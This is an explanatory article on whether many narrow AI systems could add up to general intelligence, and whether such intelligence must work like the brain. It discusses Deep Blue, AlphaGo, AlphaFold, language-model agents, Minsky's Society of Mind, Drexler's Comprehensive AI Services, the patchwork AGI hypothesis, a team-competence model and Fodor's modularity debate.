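# Whether narrow AI systems can combine into general intelligence, and whether it must work like the brain

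## Narrow systems, general systems and the two questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence when people do it. A narrow AI system, or specialist, does one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess or sorting X-rays. General intelligence, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly any cognitive task a person can, including tasks new to the system.

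The founders of the field wanted to build general systems. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" once someone had described it precisely enough (quoted in Shadbolt, *From So Simple a Beginning*, 2022). But *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), most accounts credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularizing the term AGI around 2002 as a contrast to "narrow AI".

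People who wonder how to get from narrow systems to general intelligence tend to ask two separate questions at once. The first is whether enough narrow systems, joined together, could amount to general intelligence. The second is whether general intelligence needs a design like the human brain's. It helps to know what narrow and general systems are before considering each question separately.

### Three narrow systems

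IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that thirty general-purpose processors directed 480 chips that did nothing except search chess positions. In the longer searches of the match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight array of logic circuits, laid out like a chessboard, that generated the legal moves. Another circuit scored positions on about 8,000 features, including king safety and pawn structure. The engineers could change how much each feature counted, but they could not add a feature without making a new chip. This made Deep Blue hard to improve even at chess, and it had no way to represent a hand of cards or a sentence.

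DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to learn the board game Go. In 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Hassabis explains in *AlphaGo* (2016) that it combined a search of possible moves with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The policy network picked the next move, and the value network predicted the winner. DeepMind first trained the networks on 30 million moves from human games, until they could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. AlphaGo then improved by trial and error, playing thousands of games between its own networks.

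The networks took only a description of a Go board as input. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* pointed out that the same software could not have mastered chess, although the same general approach probably could. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero supported that guess by teaching itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The magazine Scientific American reported that it won 155 of 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish and lost six. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so although the method was fairly general, each trained network could play only one game.

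AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks, along with similar sequences from related proteins, to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. But its developers had not validated it even for the related task of predicting what a single mutation does to a protein.

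All three systems lack transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. Shadbolt treats this as the basic difficulty of the field and gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011. Watson could handle so many subjects that medicine looked like a natural next use, but IBM ended up with assistants for routine medical tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* offers a rough test, which counts a system as narrow if people have to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in the task or its setting.

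The border between narrow and general systems is not sharp, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts AlphaFold 3 as "general-purpose" because researchers can adapt such models to several molecular problems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed, with five levels of generality from a single specialty to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

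### Language models, training and agents

Shadbolt wrote in 2022 that AI systems were still built for single tasks, but large language models, which would make this claim harder to defend, already existed. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its units, called neurons, descend from the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1958 as a simple model of a nerve cell. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the results, and sends a signal if the sum passes a threshold. A modern network has many such units arranged in layers and uses a smoother rule in place of the threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

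Training begins with prediction. The developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or more exactly to every possible next fragment of a word. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability, *p*, that the model gave to the fragment that really came next:

penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right fragment a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average penalty. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because the text covers most of what people write about, a single objective exposes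 one network to chemistry, contract law and computer code.

A pre-trained model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, the kind of trial and error that AlphaGo used. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can establish whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once gives "sugar cube" and justifies it,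 while a model that writes out its steps compares a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and chooses the coffee bean.

A language model on its own only outputs text. To turn it into an agent, a model that acts in steps and reacts to what it observes, developers surround it with software called a harness, or scaffold, which supplies its memory, tools and sequence of steps. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program:

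1. The harness passes the request to the model, together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model's output names a file to open. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input.
3. The model's output now contains a correction. The harness applies it, runs the program's tests, and feeds any error messages back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the harness reaches a limit and stops.

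An agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two together. How the work is divided between them also changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so the company's engineers built resets into the harness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, such fixes are assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, and they can become outdated when a better model arrives.

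It is hard to say what counts as one system. An agent is a model plus a lot of ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes, web access and other components. If such an agent proved generally intelligent, people could reasonably disagree about whether a single learner or an assembly of parts had achieved it.

### Composition and resemblance

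The question of composition is whether narrow systems, once combined, could handle nearly anything a person can, or only what they could already do separately. For example, AlphaFold, AlphaGo and ten thousand other specialists might be connected by an orchestrator, a component that divides a task, sends the pieces to other systems and combines their results. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* proposes a "society" of specialists that would have to cover enough domains, settle conflicts between its members, and carry structured information from one domain to another. The paper claims only that a society meeting these requirements may show many of the useful properties of AGI. The answer probably depends a good deal on how narrow the parts are. Agents built on language models are each fairly broad before they are combined, unlike a chess machine or a protein predictor.

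The question of resemblance is whether a generally intelligent machine must work the way a brain does. For a single task, the answer can clearly be no. Murray Campbell, one of the builders of Deep Blue, explains in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that people play chess using pattern recognition and intuition, while the machine searches through millions or billions of possibilities. Both methods reach the level of a world champion. People disagree about whether general intelligence can also be achieved in more than one way, and they often draw a comparison with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings.

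The meaning of "like a brain" also matters, because a machine can copy a brain in some respects but not others. The perceptron was a crude copy of a nerve cell. Some roboticists copy an animal's situation by giving a machine senses and limbs in a complicated environment. Shadbolt describes researchers who want machines to regulate their own internal states as living bodies do, and notes that others consider consciousness essential.

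An answer to one of the two questions leaves the other open, and examples show this better than definitions. Picture a robot whose single network follows the learning rules of living nerve cells and acquires every skill from the same stream of experience. It would be brain-like, and it would be one learner. Now picture a machine with separate modules for vision, memory and movement, each modeled on a region of the brain and connected as those regions are. That would be brain-like too, but made of many parts. (The brain itself lends support to both pictures. It learns across a huge range of tasks, and Shadbolt also writes of its "rich layering of systems".)

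Designs that depart from the brain divide in the same way. A language model is one network with one initial training objective. Its neurons are only loosely inspired by biology, and it learns from far more text than any person could read. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarizes Eric Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services, which instead combines separate services in a layout unlike the brain's. One service might model the world, another might plan and a third might make decisions, with each one's output serving as input to the next. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but the collection can be very competent.

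If combining many narrow systems failed to produce general intelligence, that would not show that machines must work like the brain, because they might only need to learn as one system.

### Four views, and where they part

The assembly view holds that general intelligence can come from narrow systems working together, while the single-learner view holds that it must come from one system that learns broadly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. DeepMind leaned towards the single-learner view in 2017. Its ultimate goal, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported, was an AI that could learn a wide variety of skills without hand tuning by programmers, though having that goal is weaker than claiming that no other route exists. Tomašev and colleagues work at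 what is now Google DeepMind, so both views have had some support within the same company.

The other two views concern whether general intelligence must work like the brain. The brain-based view is that it needs important features of the human brain or mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is close to this view. His "nouvelle AI" belonged to a movement that looked for the foundations of intelligence in animals with nervous systems, senses and bodies, though it favored insects over people as models. The different-mechanism view is that general intelligence could work by means quite unlike the brain's. Patrick Winston, who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us."

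The four views form two pairs of rivals, and a person can hold one view from each pair. Drexler's services, for instance, fit both the assembly view and the different-mechanism view. The burden of proof is uneven, because the single-learner and brain-based views each say that something *must* be so, and one working counterexample would refute them. The assembly and different-mechanism views claim only that something is possible, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence against them, but they are also less informative.

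Much of the disagreement is about four points, one of which is how to measure breadth. A group of specialized systems that covered 95 percent of the tasks in an office would look general if we counted tasks, but might look narrow if we tested how fast it learns the remaining 5 percent.

People also disagree about what happens when AI systems are combined. The group may gain abilities that no single system has, but the systems have to exchange and check information, which uses computing power and can spread errors.

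A language model is a single network, but inside it might hold broadly usable abilities or a very large number of separate skills. In the second case, the distinction between one learner and an assembly of narrow systems becomes less clear.

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means adding computing power, data or parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights) while keeping the basic method the same. Some researchers expect scaling, together with reinforcement learning and better harnesses, to lead to general intelligence. Others expect this approach to fall short because the models lack something that brains have.

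## The case that narrow systems can add up to general intelligence

We mostly judge how general a mind is by what it can do. Someone who can write a letter, read a map, settle a quarrel and pick up a new card game counts as generally intelligent, and nobody asks whether one part of the brain did the work or a hundred. The assembly view applies the same standard to machines. Its basic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

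1. General intelligence is the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people do.
2. For each kind of task, some specialist can do it.
3. An orchestrator can divide any job into tasks of these kinds and send each one to the right specialist.
4. So enough specialists, together with an orchestrator, are generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The definition of general intelligence is open to challenge because it leaves out how a system manages its tasks. The definition is also more demanding than it looks, because people do tasks that are new to them, so specialists for every familiar task would not be enough.

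There is good evidence that engineers can build specialist systems for familiar tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go, and engineers have built narrow systems for many other tasks that people singled out. They can also add specialists one at a time, and a failure with one doesn't harm the others.

The assembly view depends mostly on the orchestrator, which has to handle the whole range of tasks. Suppose a man asks whether his elderly mother should move in with his family. The answer depends on her health, the stairs, the family's money and how well she gets on with her grandchildren. The orchestrator has to identify these considerations before any specialist can help. If doing that requires general intelligence, then the orchestrator is the general intelligence and the specialists are its tools. Critics raise both this objection and the problem of new tasks,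 and the best versions of the assembly view differ mainly in how they respond to the two.

### Coordination without an intelligent coordinator

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that no part of an intelligent system had to be intelligent, including the part that coordinates the others. He developed the idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book about the human mind. In its prologue, he describes a mind as a large number of small processes, which he calls agents. Each does something simple "that needs no mind or thought at all", and intelligence comes from joining them in the right ways. These agents are much smaller than today's AI agents, each about as complicated as a short piece of a computer program.

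Minsky works through an example in *The World of Blocks*, an early section of the book, in which a child builds a tower. An agent called Builder runs the job, and the work passes down through layers of simpler agents:

- Builder picks a place to start, turns on Add again and again, and stops when the tower is high enough.
- Add turns on Find, Get and Put.
- Find uses See to locate a block. Get moves the hand and grasps the block. Put moves the hand to the top of the tower and releases the block there.

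Builder contains only a few switches that turn other agents on and off, yet the whole group appears to an outside observer to know how to build towers. Minsky explains that this ability depends on how the agents are connected as well as on what each one does, so the same agents with different connections might build nothing.

He then says that a theory that explains intelligence by its parts must not include any intelligent part, a rule directly relevant to the orchestrator. Otherwise, the theory is like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent seems to need to do something complicated, the theorist has to replace it with a group of simpler agents.

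This rule is hard to follow even when building a toy tower. Find must not pick a block that is already holding the tower up, so it has to take account of Builder's goal. If the tower sways, the system has to work out whether the base is weak or the last block landed badly. Minsky attributes such judgments to common sense, which he regards as an immense collection of separately learned rules and exceptions. He may be right, but most of the agents would still have to be identified.

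Minsky also needed a way to settle conflicts between agents. *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988), a short excerpt from the book, draws on experiments by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Young children tend to think that a drink has grown when someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass. Minsky imagines one agent, Tall, that signals "more" and another, Thin, that signals "less", while a third, Confined, registers that no liquid came or went. He gives an older child two managers as well, Appearance and History. Appearance passes on the signal from Tall or Thin, but when both are active it gives no signal, and History decides according to Confined.

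The older child gets the right answer, although neither manager has any concept of volume. The grouping matters, since putting Tall and Confined under the same manager would make the child's judgments worse. Minsky, who credited the idea to his collaborator Seymour Papert, concluded that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills a person already has. If the idea is right, a collection of specialists could become more capable without gaining new specialists.

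*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes another of Minsky's devices, the K-line, which in effect uses memory to route problems to agents. When a group of agents solves a problem, a K-line forms that can turn the same group on again for a similar problem later. No agent has to analyze the new problem and choose the group, though something still has to detect the similarity.

The theory grew out of work on a robot that Minsky, Papert and their students built in the late 1960s, which used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. The group found that no single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, and also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. Most of their colleagues thought about problem solving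 differently. Singh quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver "should be a single personality" exploring its goals as a traveler explores the countryside.

The evidence from the robot is now dated, however. Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that networks trained on images had reached roughly human accuracy at sorting pictures into 1,000 classes. So at least some of what seemed to need many methods in 1970 needed only one, given enough examples. Singh also reports that few people had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, partly because he presented it in fragments. The theory explains in detail how a society of simple parts could be intelligent, but it still has no working system to support it.

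Minsky gives another reason for favoring many parts in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*. He argues that people get through life without disastrous mistakes because they have several ways to reach each goal and switch to another when one fails. On this view, each method can be imperfect as long as they do not all fail at once.

### Adding specialists on demand

A fixed society will fail at any task that its members cannot handle between them. Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way around this in his Comprehensive AI Services model. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His main claim is that one of these services could be developing new services.

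Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and no existing system can read its images. In Drexler's scheme, a group of development services would take over:

1. One service interprets the hospital's request and asks about anything unclear.
2. Others suggest possible designs, then build and test a system that reads the new scans.
3. Further services monitor the system in use, collect feedback from the doctors, and prepare upgrades.

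The new reader then joins the collection, and the next hospital with the same scanner can use it immediately. Because the system can add specialists in this way, it isn't limited to a fixed list. Drexler even equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, wherever in the system that ability is located.

Drexler points out that learning and competence can exist separately, even in people. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but an expert for performing well. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new memories, we would still recognize his intelligence when he solved a hard problem. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. In Comprehensive AI Services, each specialist can likewise stay fixed while the development services do the learning for the whole collection.

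Drexler argues that advances in AI will automate AI research because they will gradually automate all human tasks, and the tasks involved in AI research are human tasks. The argument is valid, but accepting its first premise means accepting nearly everything a skeptic would dispute. A more useful part of his case is that AI research breaks down into jobs such as designing benchmarks, choosing algorithms and testing products, none of which requires competence at everything.

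His examples from 2017 included programs that searched for better network designs, but only among possibilities that people had defined. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Machines have since taken on much larger development tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI has converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This makes automated development far more believable than it was in 2019. It supports an assembly of *narrow* systems less strongly, because the agents that write software today run on language models, which are already broad. If only a broad system can build the missing specialist, the collection depends on having a broad system.

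Drexler also has a concrete proposal for routing. A neural network can turn a description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar things get similar lists. If a system did this for every service and for each incoming task, it could compare them with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* is the embedding of the task and *b* is the embedding of a service. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the lists as vectors, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. The orchestrator would send the task to the service with the highest score.

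Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor that represents all possible tasks. A narrow service covers a small tile and a broad one a large tile. A task that falls in a gap between tiles drops to a second floor, where systems can train a new service for it. These systems cover many more tasks but are slow and expensive the first time. Below them, Drexler imagines a third floor of research systems that search for new designs and training methods. In this picture, a collection of services could be general even though no single service covers every task.

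The matching step is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that picks the 100 nearest neighbors out of more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. The Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products, though a shop loses little from a bad recommendation. The method also works only if someone has already divided the job into tasks, so it would help the man with the elderly mother only after his question had been split into several smaller ones.

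Drexler's main evidence that narrow systems can be combined into general intelligence is human organizations. A chemical company can do things that no chemist, accountant or engineer could do alone, and its staff learned their trades separately and at the same time. He thought machines would follow the same pattern, and found it hard to imagine a single system generalizing across the full range of human knowledge. Language models have since covered much more of that range than he seems to have expected. The comparison with companies is also weakened by a point Singh makes about Minsky's use of the word "society", that the members of a human society are general-purpose. Unlike AlphaFold, an accountant who moves to the sales department can learn the work and will notice when a request makes no sense.

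### An assembly that nobody designed

Minsky and Drexler both describe systems that someone could set out to build. In their patchwork AGI hypothesis of December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence could arise without anyone planning it, among agents that different people built for their own purposes. They give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and agent D, which can run code, analyzes the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary, completing a financial analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

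The example is modest because the agents differ partly in their tools, and a developer could give one agent the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code. If a group succeeds only because its members have different tools, its success is weak evidence that intelligence can come from joining parts. Tomašev and colleagues also identify a deeper source of difference. Developers tune the harness around a model to a particular field, which often makes it perform worse in others, so even agents with the same underlying model come to specialize.

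They argue that such agents would multiply for economic reasons. The most capable general models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents, and for software that directs each job to a suitable one. As this market grew, AGI would emerge as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than as a single all-capable model.

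The strength of this argument depends on prices, which are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this objection and respond that specialists may still be slightly cheaper. But once a general model can do a job for a fraction of a cent, a slight saving might not be worth the trouble of finding and checking a specialist. Even if the argument is right, it shows that people will build many specialists, not that those specialists would add up to general intelligence.

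Agents can combine their abilities only if they can find and use one another. Companies have begun to adopt shared standards for this, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come late, if at all. The network could become dense quickly if connecting them becomes very easy.

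The change could also be sudden, because a better orchestrator might make a network much more capable if its agents already had the necessary skills. A network might also have no orchestrator, and its agents would buy skills from one another instead. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow expert or physical jobs, as long as the AI agents set the goals and did the coordinating. That condition matters because any group becomes general if it can hand its hard problems to a person.

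A patchwork AGI would have no launch date, and it might go unrecognized for a while. The main sign that Tomašev and colleagues propose is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. They suggest that monitors track three things:

- the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability
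- whether stable, tightly connected clusters form within the network, which they call "intelligence cores"

Of these criteria, the range of domains matters most. A calculator and a printer can together produce a printed sum, which neither can do alone, but nobody would call the pair intelligent. Clusters are a less reliable sign, because a payment network or an advertising exchange would presumably form them too. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that general intelligence may emerge gradually, in which case an observer would learn more from trends than from any threshold.

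All of this concerns groups whose members are not general. Genewein and colleagues discuss large collectives as a route from AGI to superintelligence, but they start with systems that are already general, so success on that route would not support the view that narrow systems can add up to general intelligence.

### What a mixed team gains

None of these proposals says how much a group gains by combining different skills. Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, built an economic model that puts numbers on it. In their main example, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, imagine a firm whose product needs both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, which they write as (9, 1). A writer is the reverse, (1, 9). They define the competence of a team, *L*, as the harmonic mean of its average skills:

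*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* is the team's average coding skill and *b* is its average writing skill. The harmonic mean is the right average for speeds over a fixed distance. Someone who cycles to a village at 9 kilometers an hour and trudges back over the same road at 1 kilometer an hour averages 1.8, because the slow half takes up nearly all the time. In the same way, a lone coder has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has an average of 5 in both skills, so its competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5.

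It helps to set these results beside the ordinary average, and to add a generalist who is mediocre at both jobs:

| Who does the work | Coding | Writing | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Writer alone | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Generalist alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coders and writers in equal numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An employer who tested candidates one at a time would prefer the generalist to either specialist, but the mixed team outperforms any of them alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence" and use it to explain how teams of people could outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. The same arithmetic applies to a team of specialized AI models.

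In the column of ordinary averages, a lone coder already scores 5, and adding a writer doesn't raise the score. The team's gain therefore depends on the assumption that its weakest skill holds it back. That assumption is reasonable for many jobs with several necessary parts, such as producing software that needs a manual, but less reasonable when excelling at one skill is enough, as it can be in proving a theorem.

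The model treats coordination separately from competence. Each worker has a further number, *c* here, for how well that person works with others. For a team of *m* workers with average coordination *c*:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75 × *m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work. It rises quickly at first and then levels off, and can never exceed about 5.75. The last factor combines two effects of having more colleagues: people build on one another's work, but they also have to spread their attention more thinly. When *c* is below 1, the loss of attention is greater and this factor shrinks as the team grows. Output per worker therefore reaches a peak, at a team size of

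*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best team size is six. A mixed team of six produces 13.8 units per worker. Putting twelve people in one team would lower output per worker to about 13.2, so they would produce more as two teams of six. Raising their competence would increase output at every team size but leave the best size at six. Better coordination would raise the best size to between 16 and 17 workers at 0.9 and to 174 at 0.99.

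At exactly 1, the last factor disappears, and output per worker keeps rising slowly towards its ceiling. Above 1, the last factor grows with the team, so output per worker rises without limit as the team grows. Imas and colleagues call such workers "supercooperative", and in their model a single giant firm takes over any market that is large enough. People do not reach this level because they have limited attention, lose information whenever they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model might, since they can pass on their complete working state and share a goal. Imas and colleagues consider current models still fairly poor at coordinating, and they leave open whether AI will ever exceed 1.

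The model also applies to the orchestrator. Imas and colleagues add a coordinator with skills of only (1, 1) but a coordination of 0.97. Alone, the coordinator would produce about 2.3 units, less than anyone else, but adding it to a mixed team of six raises the team's output from about 83 to 91. So a component could be worse than every specialist at every task and still improve the system, as the assembly view requires. But the model represents coordination as a single number and assumes the difficult part of the original argument, which is how a coordinator recognizes which work belongs to whom.

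The two ways a team can improve, coordinating better and mixing different skills, are also in tension. Copies of one model may coordinate well because they are identical, but for the same reason they gain nothing from mixing. A million copies of the coder still have an average of (9, 1) and a competence of 1.8. A team of different specialists would gain competence but might lose much of the ease of coordination.

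These numbers come from a model, not from measurements. Imas and colleagues chose the skills and formulas to make the mechanism clear. They admit that the formula for output is a little ad hoc and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The example shows that a group can be far more competent than any of its members *if* the work depends on its weakest part and the members can divide the work sensibly.

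The harmonic mean also falls sharply when a skill is missing altogether. Suppose a new job needs a third skill, in which all the coders and writers score 0.1. Their team's competence across the three skills would be about 0.29, down from 5. If a development service like Drexler's then supplied one specialist with a 9 in the new skill and a 1 in each of the others, the competence of the team, now seven members, would rise to about 2.5. Mediocre specialists would reduce competence much less than a missing one. If the coders and writers scored 5 in their own fields instead of 9, the original team would still have a competence of 3 for the original two skills.

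## The case that generality must come from one broad learner

A team can fill a gap in its skills only if someone notices the gap and can find a specialist to fill it. People who hold the single-learner view think an assembly of narrow systems would repeatedly fail to do this, because tasks that nobody prepared for keep coming up.

### A list that is never complete

Suppose engineers have built 1,000 specialists with one skill each, and a typical job needs five of them. Arranging a funeral abroad, for instance, takes some law, some budgeting, some knowledge of religion, a grasp of the rules for air freight, and tact. The number of different sets of five is

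(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

If engineers built one system per second, they would need about 260,000 years to build one for every set. Most of the sets would be useless, but if only one in a million matched a real job, engineers would still have to build more than eight million systems.

Supporters of the assembly view don't propose to do this, though. An orchestrator could combine 1,000 skills as jobs arrive, much as someone who knows a few thousand words can produce sentences that nobody has heard before. So the count rules out a stock of ready-made solutions, but not an assembly that combines its skills afresh each time. Large numbers of possibilities can even favor specialists. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) point out in *Modularity in Cognition* that a mind could draw a practically endless number of inferences from its data. A mechanism with a narrow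 job can ignore most of them because its design already contains information about the problem, while a general learner has to narrow them down some other way.

Combining skills also requires a job that can be divided into parts. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that many complex jobs can be. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler, his example is writing the response itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and essays, that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays. It is hard to know how many jobs are like this. Preparing a tax return is far easier to divide than writing a eulogy, but newspapers have long divided the writing of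 an article between reporters and editors.

The list of basic skills is open-ended too. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that new employees become useful by learning about their own small part of the world, such as what a particular client likes, and that nobody could have taught them all of this in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed connect this to the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent's mind, if only because it contains many other minds. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to its current situation.

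If no specialist has learned what the client likes, an orchestrator cannot supply that knowledge by combining their skills. Something in the system has to keep learning after its developers release it. This doesn't require a single learner, because each specialist could keep learning about its own part of the world, as the members of a firm do.

### Deciding which specialist to use

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different difficulty in a debate about the human mind. In 1983 he described mental modules, reflex-like devices that each process one narrow type of information without using the rest of what a person knows. He thought perception worked this way but reasoning did not. Other researchers went further, defending "massive modularity", the thesis that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules. Their modules are evolved parts of a brain, but the arguments on both sides apply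 to any collection of specialists.

Fodor's objection is known as the input problem. Barrett and Kurzban explain it with his example of a system that has one module for triangles and another for squares. When a shape arrives, something has to send it to the right module. That sorter must accept both triangles and squares, so it is less specialized than either module. Adding modules for faces, voices and contracts would require a sorter that accepts those as well. Splitting the sorter into several narrower ones doesn't help, because something would then have to sort the inputs between them.

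This is harmless with triangles and squares, since the sorter only has to count corners, but it is more serious when the right category is unclear. A woman might come home to find the back door open, a strange smell in the kitchen, and a dog that won't get up. She would have to decide whether to call the police, the gas company or a vet, and she couldn't do that well without knowing a little about burglary, gas leaks and dogs. An orchestrator would often face the same problem.

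In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered Fodor with a comparison from biochemistry. The enzymes in a cell share a common pool of chemicals, but each enzyme has a site that fits only certain molecules, so the cell needs no dispatcher to route molecules to the right enzyme. Similarly, eyes and ears are both exposed to light and sound, but each responds to only one. A machine could put every task in a shared space and let each specialist take the tasks that match it.

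This answers the version of the input problem that is supposed to make massive modularity incoherent. It works less well for the woman with the dog, whose evidence fits three locks at once. *On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly rejects the claim that a fully modular mind is impossible in principle, but accepts that getting information to the right process is a real practical problem. It adds that every theory of the mind faces this problem. A single learner also has to use the right part of its knowledge, and calling it one system doesn't explain how it does so.

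Another reason Fodor doubted that modules could reason is that any fact a person knows might matter when they look for the best explanation of something. A juror who remembers that there was thick fog on the night of a murder may stop believing an eyewitness, even though nobody in court mentioned the weather. The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2001), in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, describes a simple module that would miss relevant facts like this. Given a belief *p* and a rule "if *p*, then *q*", it concludes *q*. If the person already has good evidence that *q* is false, they should reconsider *p* or the rule, but the module has no access to that evidence and adds *q* to their beliefs anyway.

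Sperber nonetheless thinks that a system of such modules could respond to context. He imagines waking up to a wet street. He would normally infer that it had rained, but not if he remembers that the city washes the street on the first of every month and that today is the first. Fodor's argument seems to require some higher process that searches memory for the washing schedule. Sperber suggests that modules might instead compete for limited processing resources. The wet street and the date together make the schedule more salient, so the module that uses it is more likely to get those resources. The whole system then responds to context, although no single module does. Sperber admits that this is only a vague line of inquiry that nobody has ruled out.

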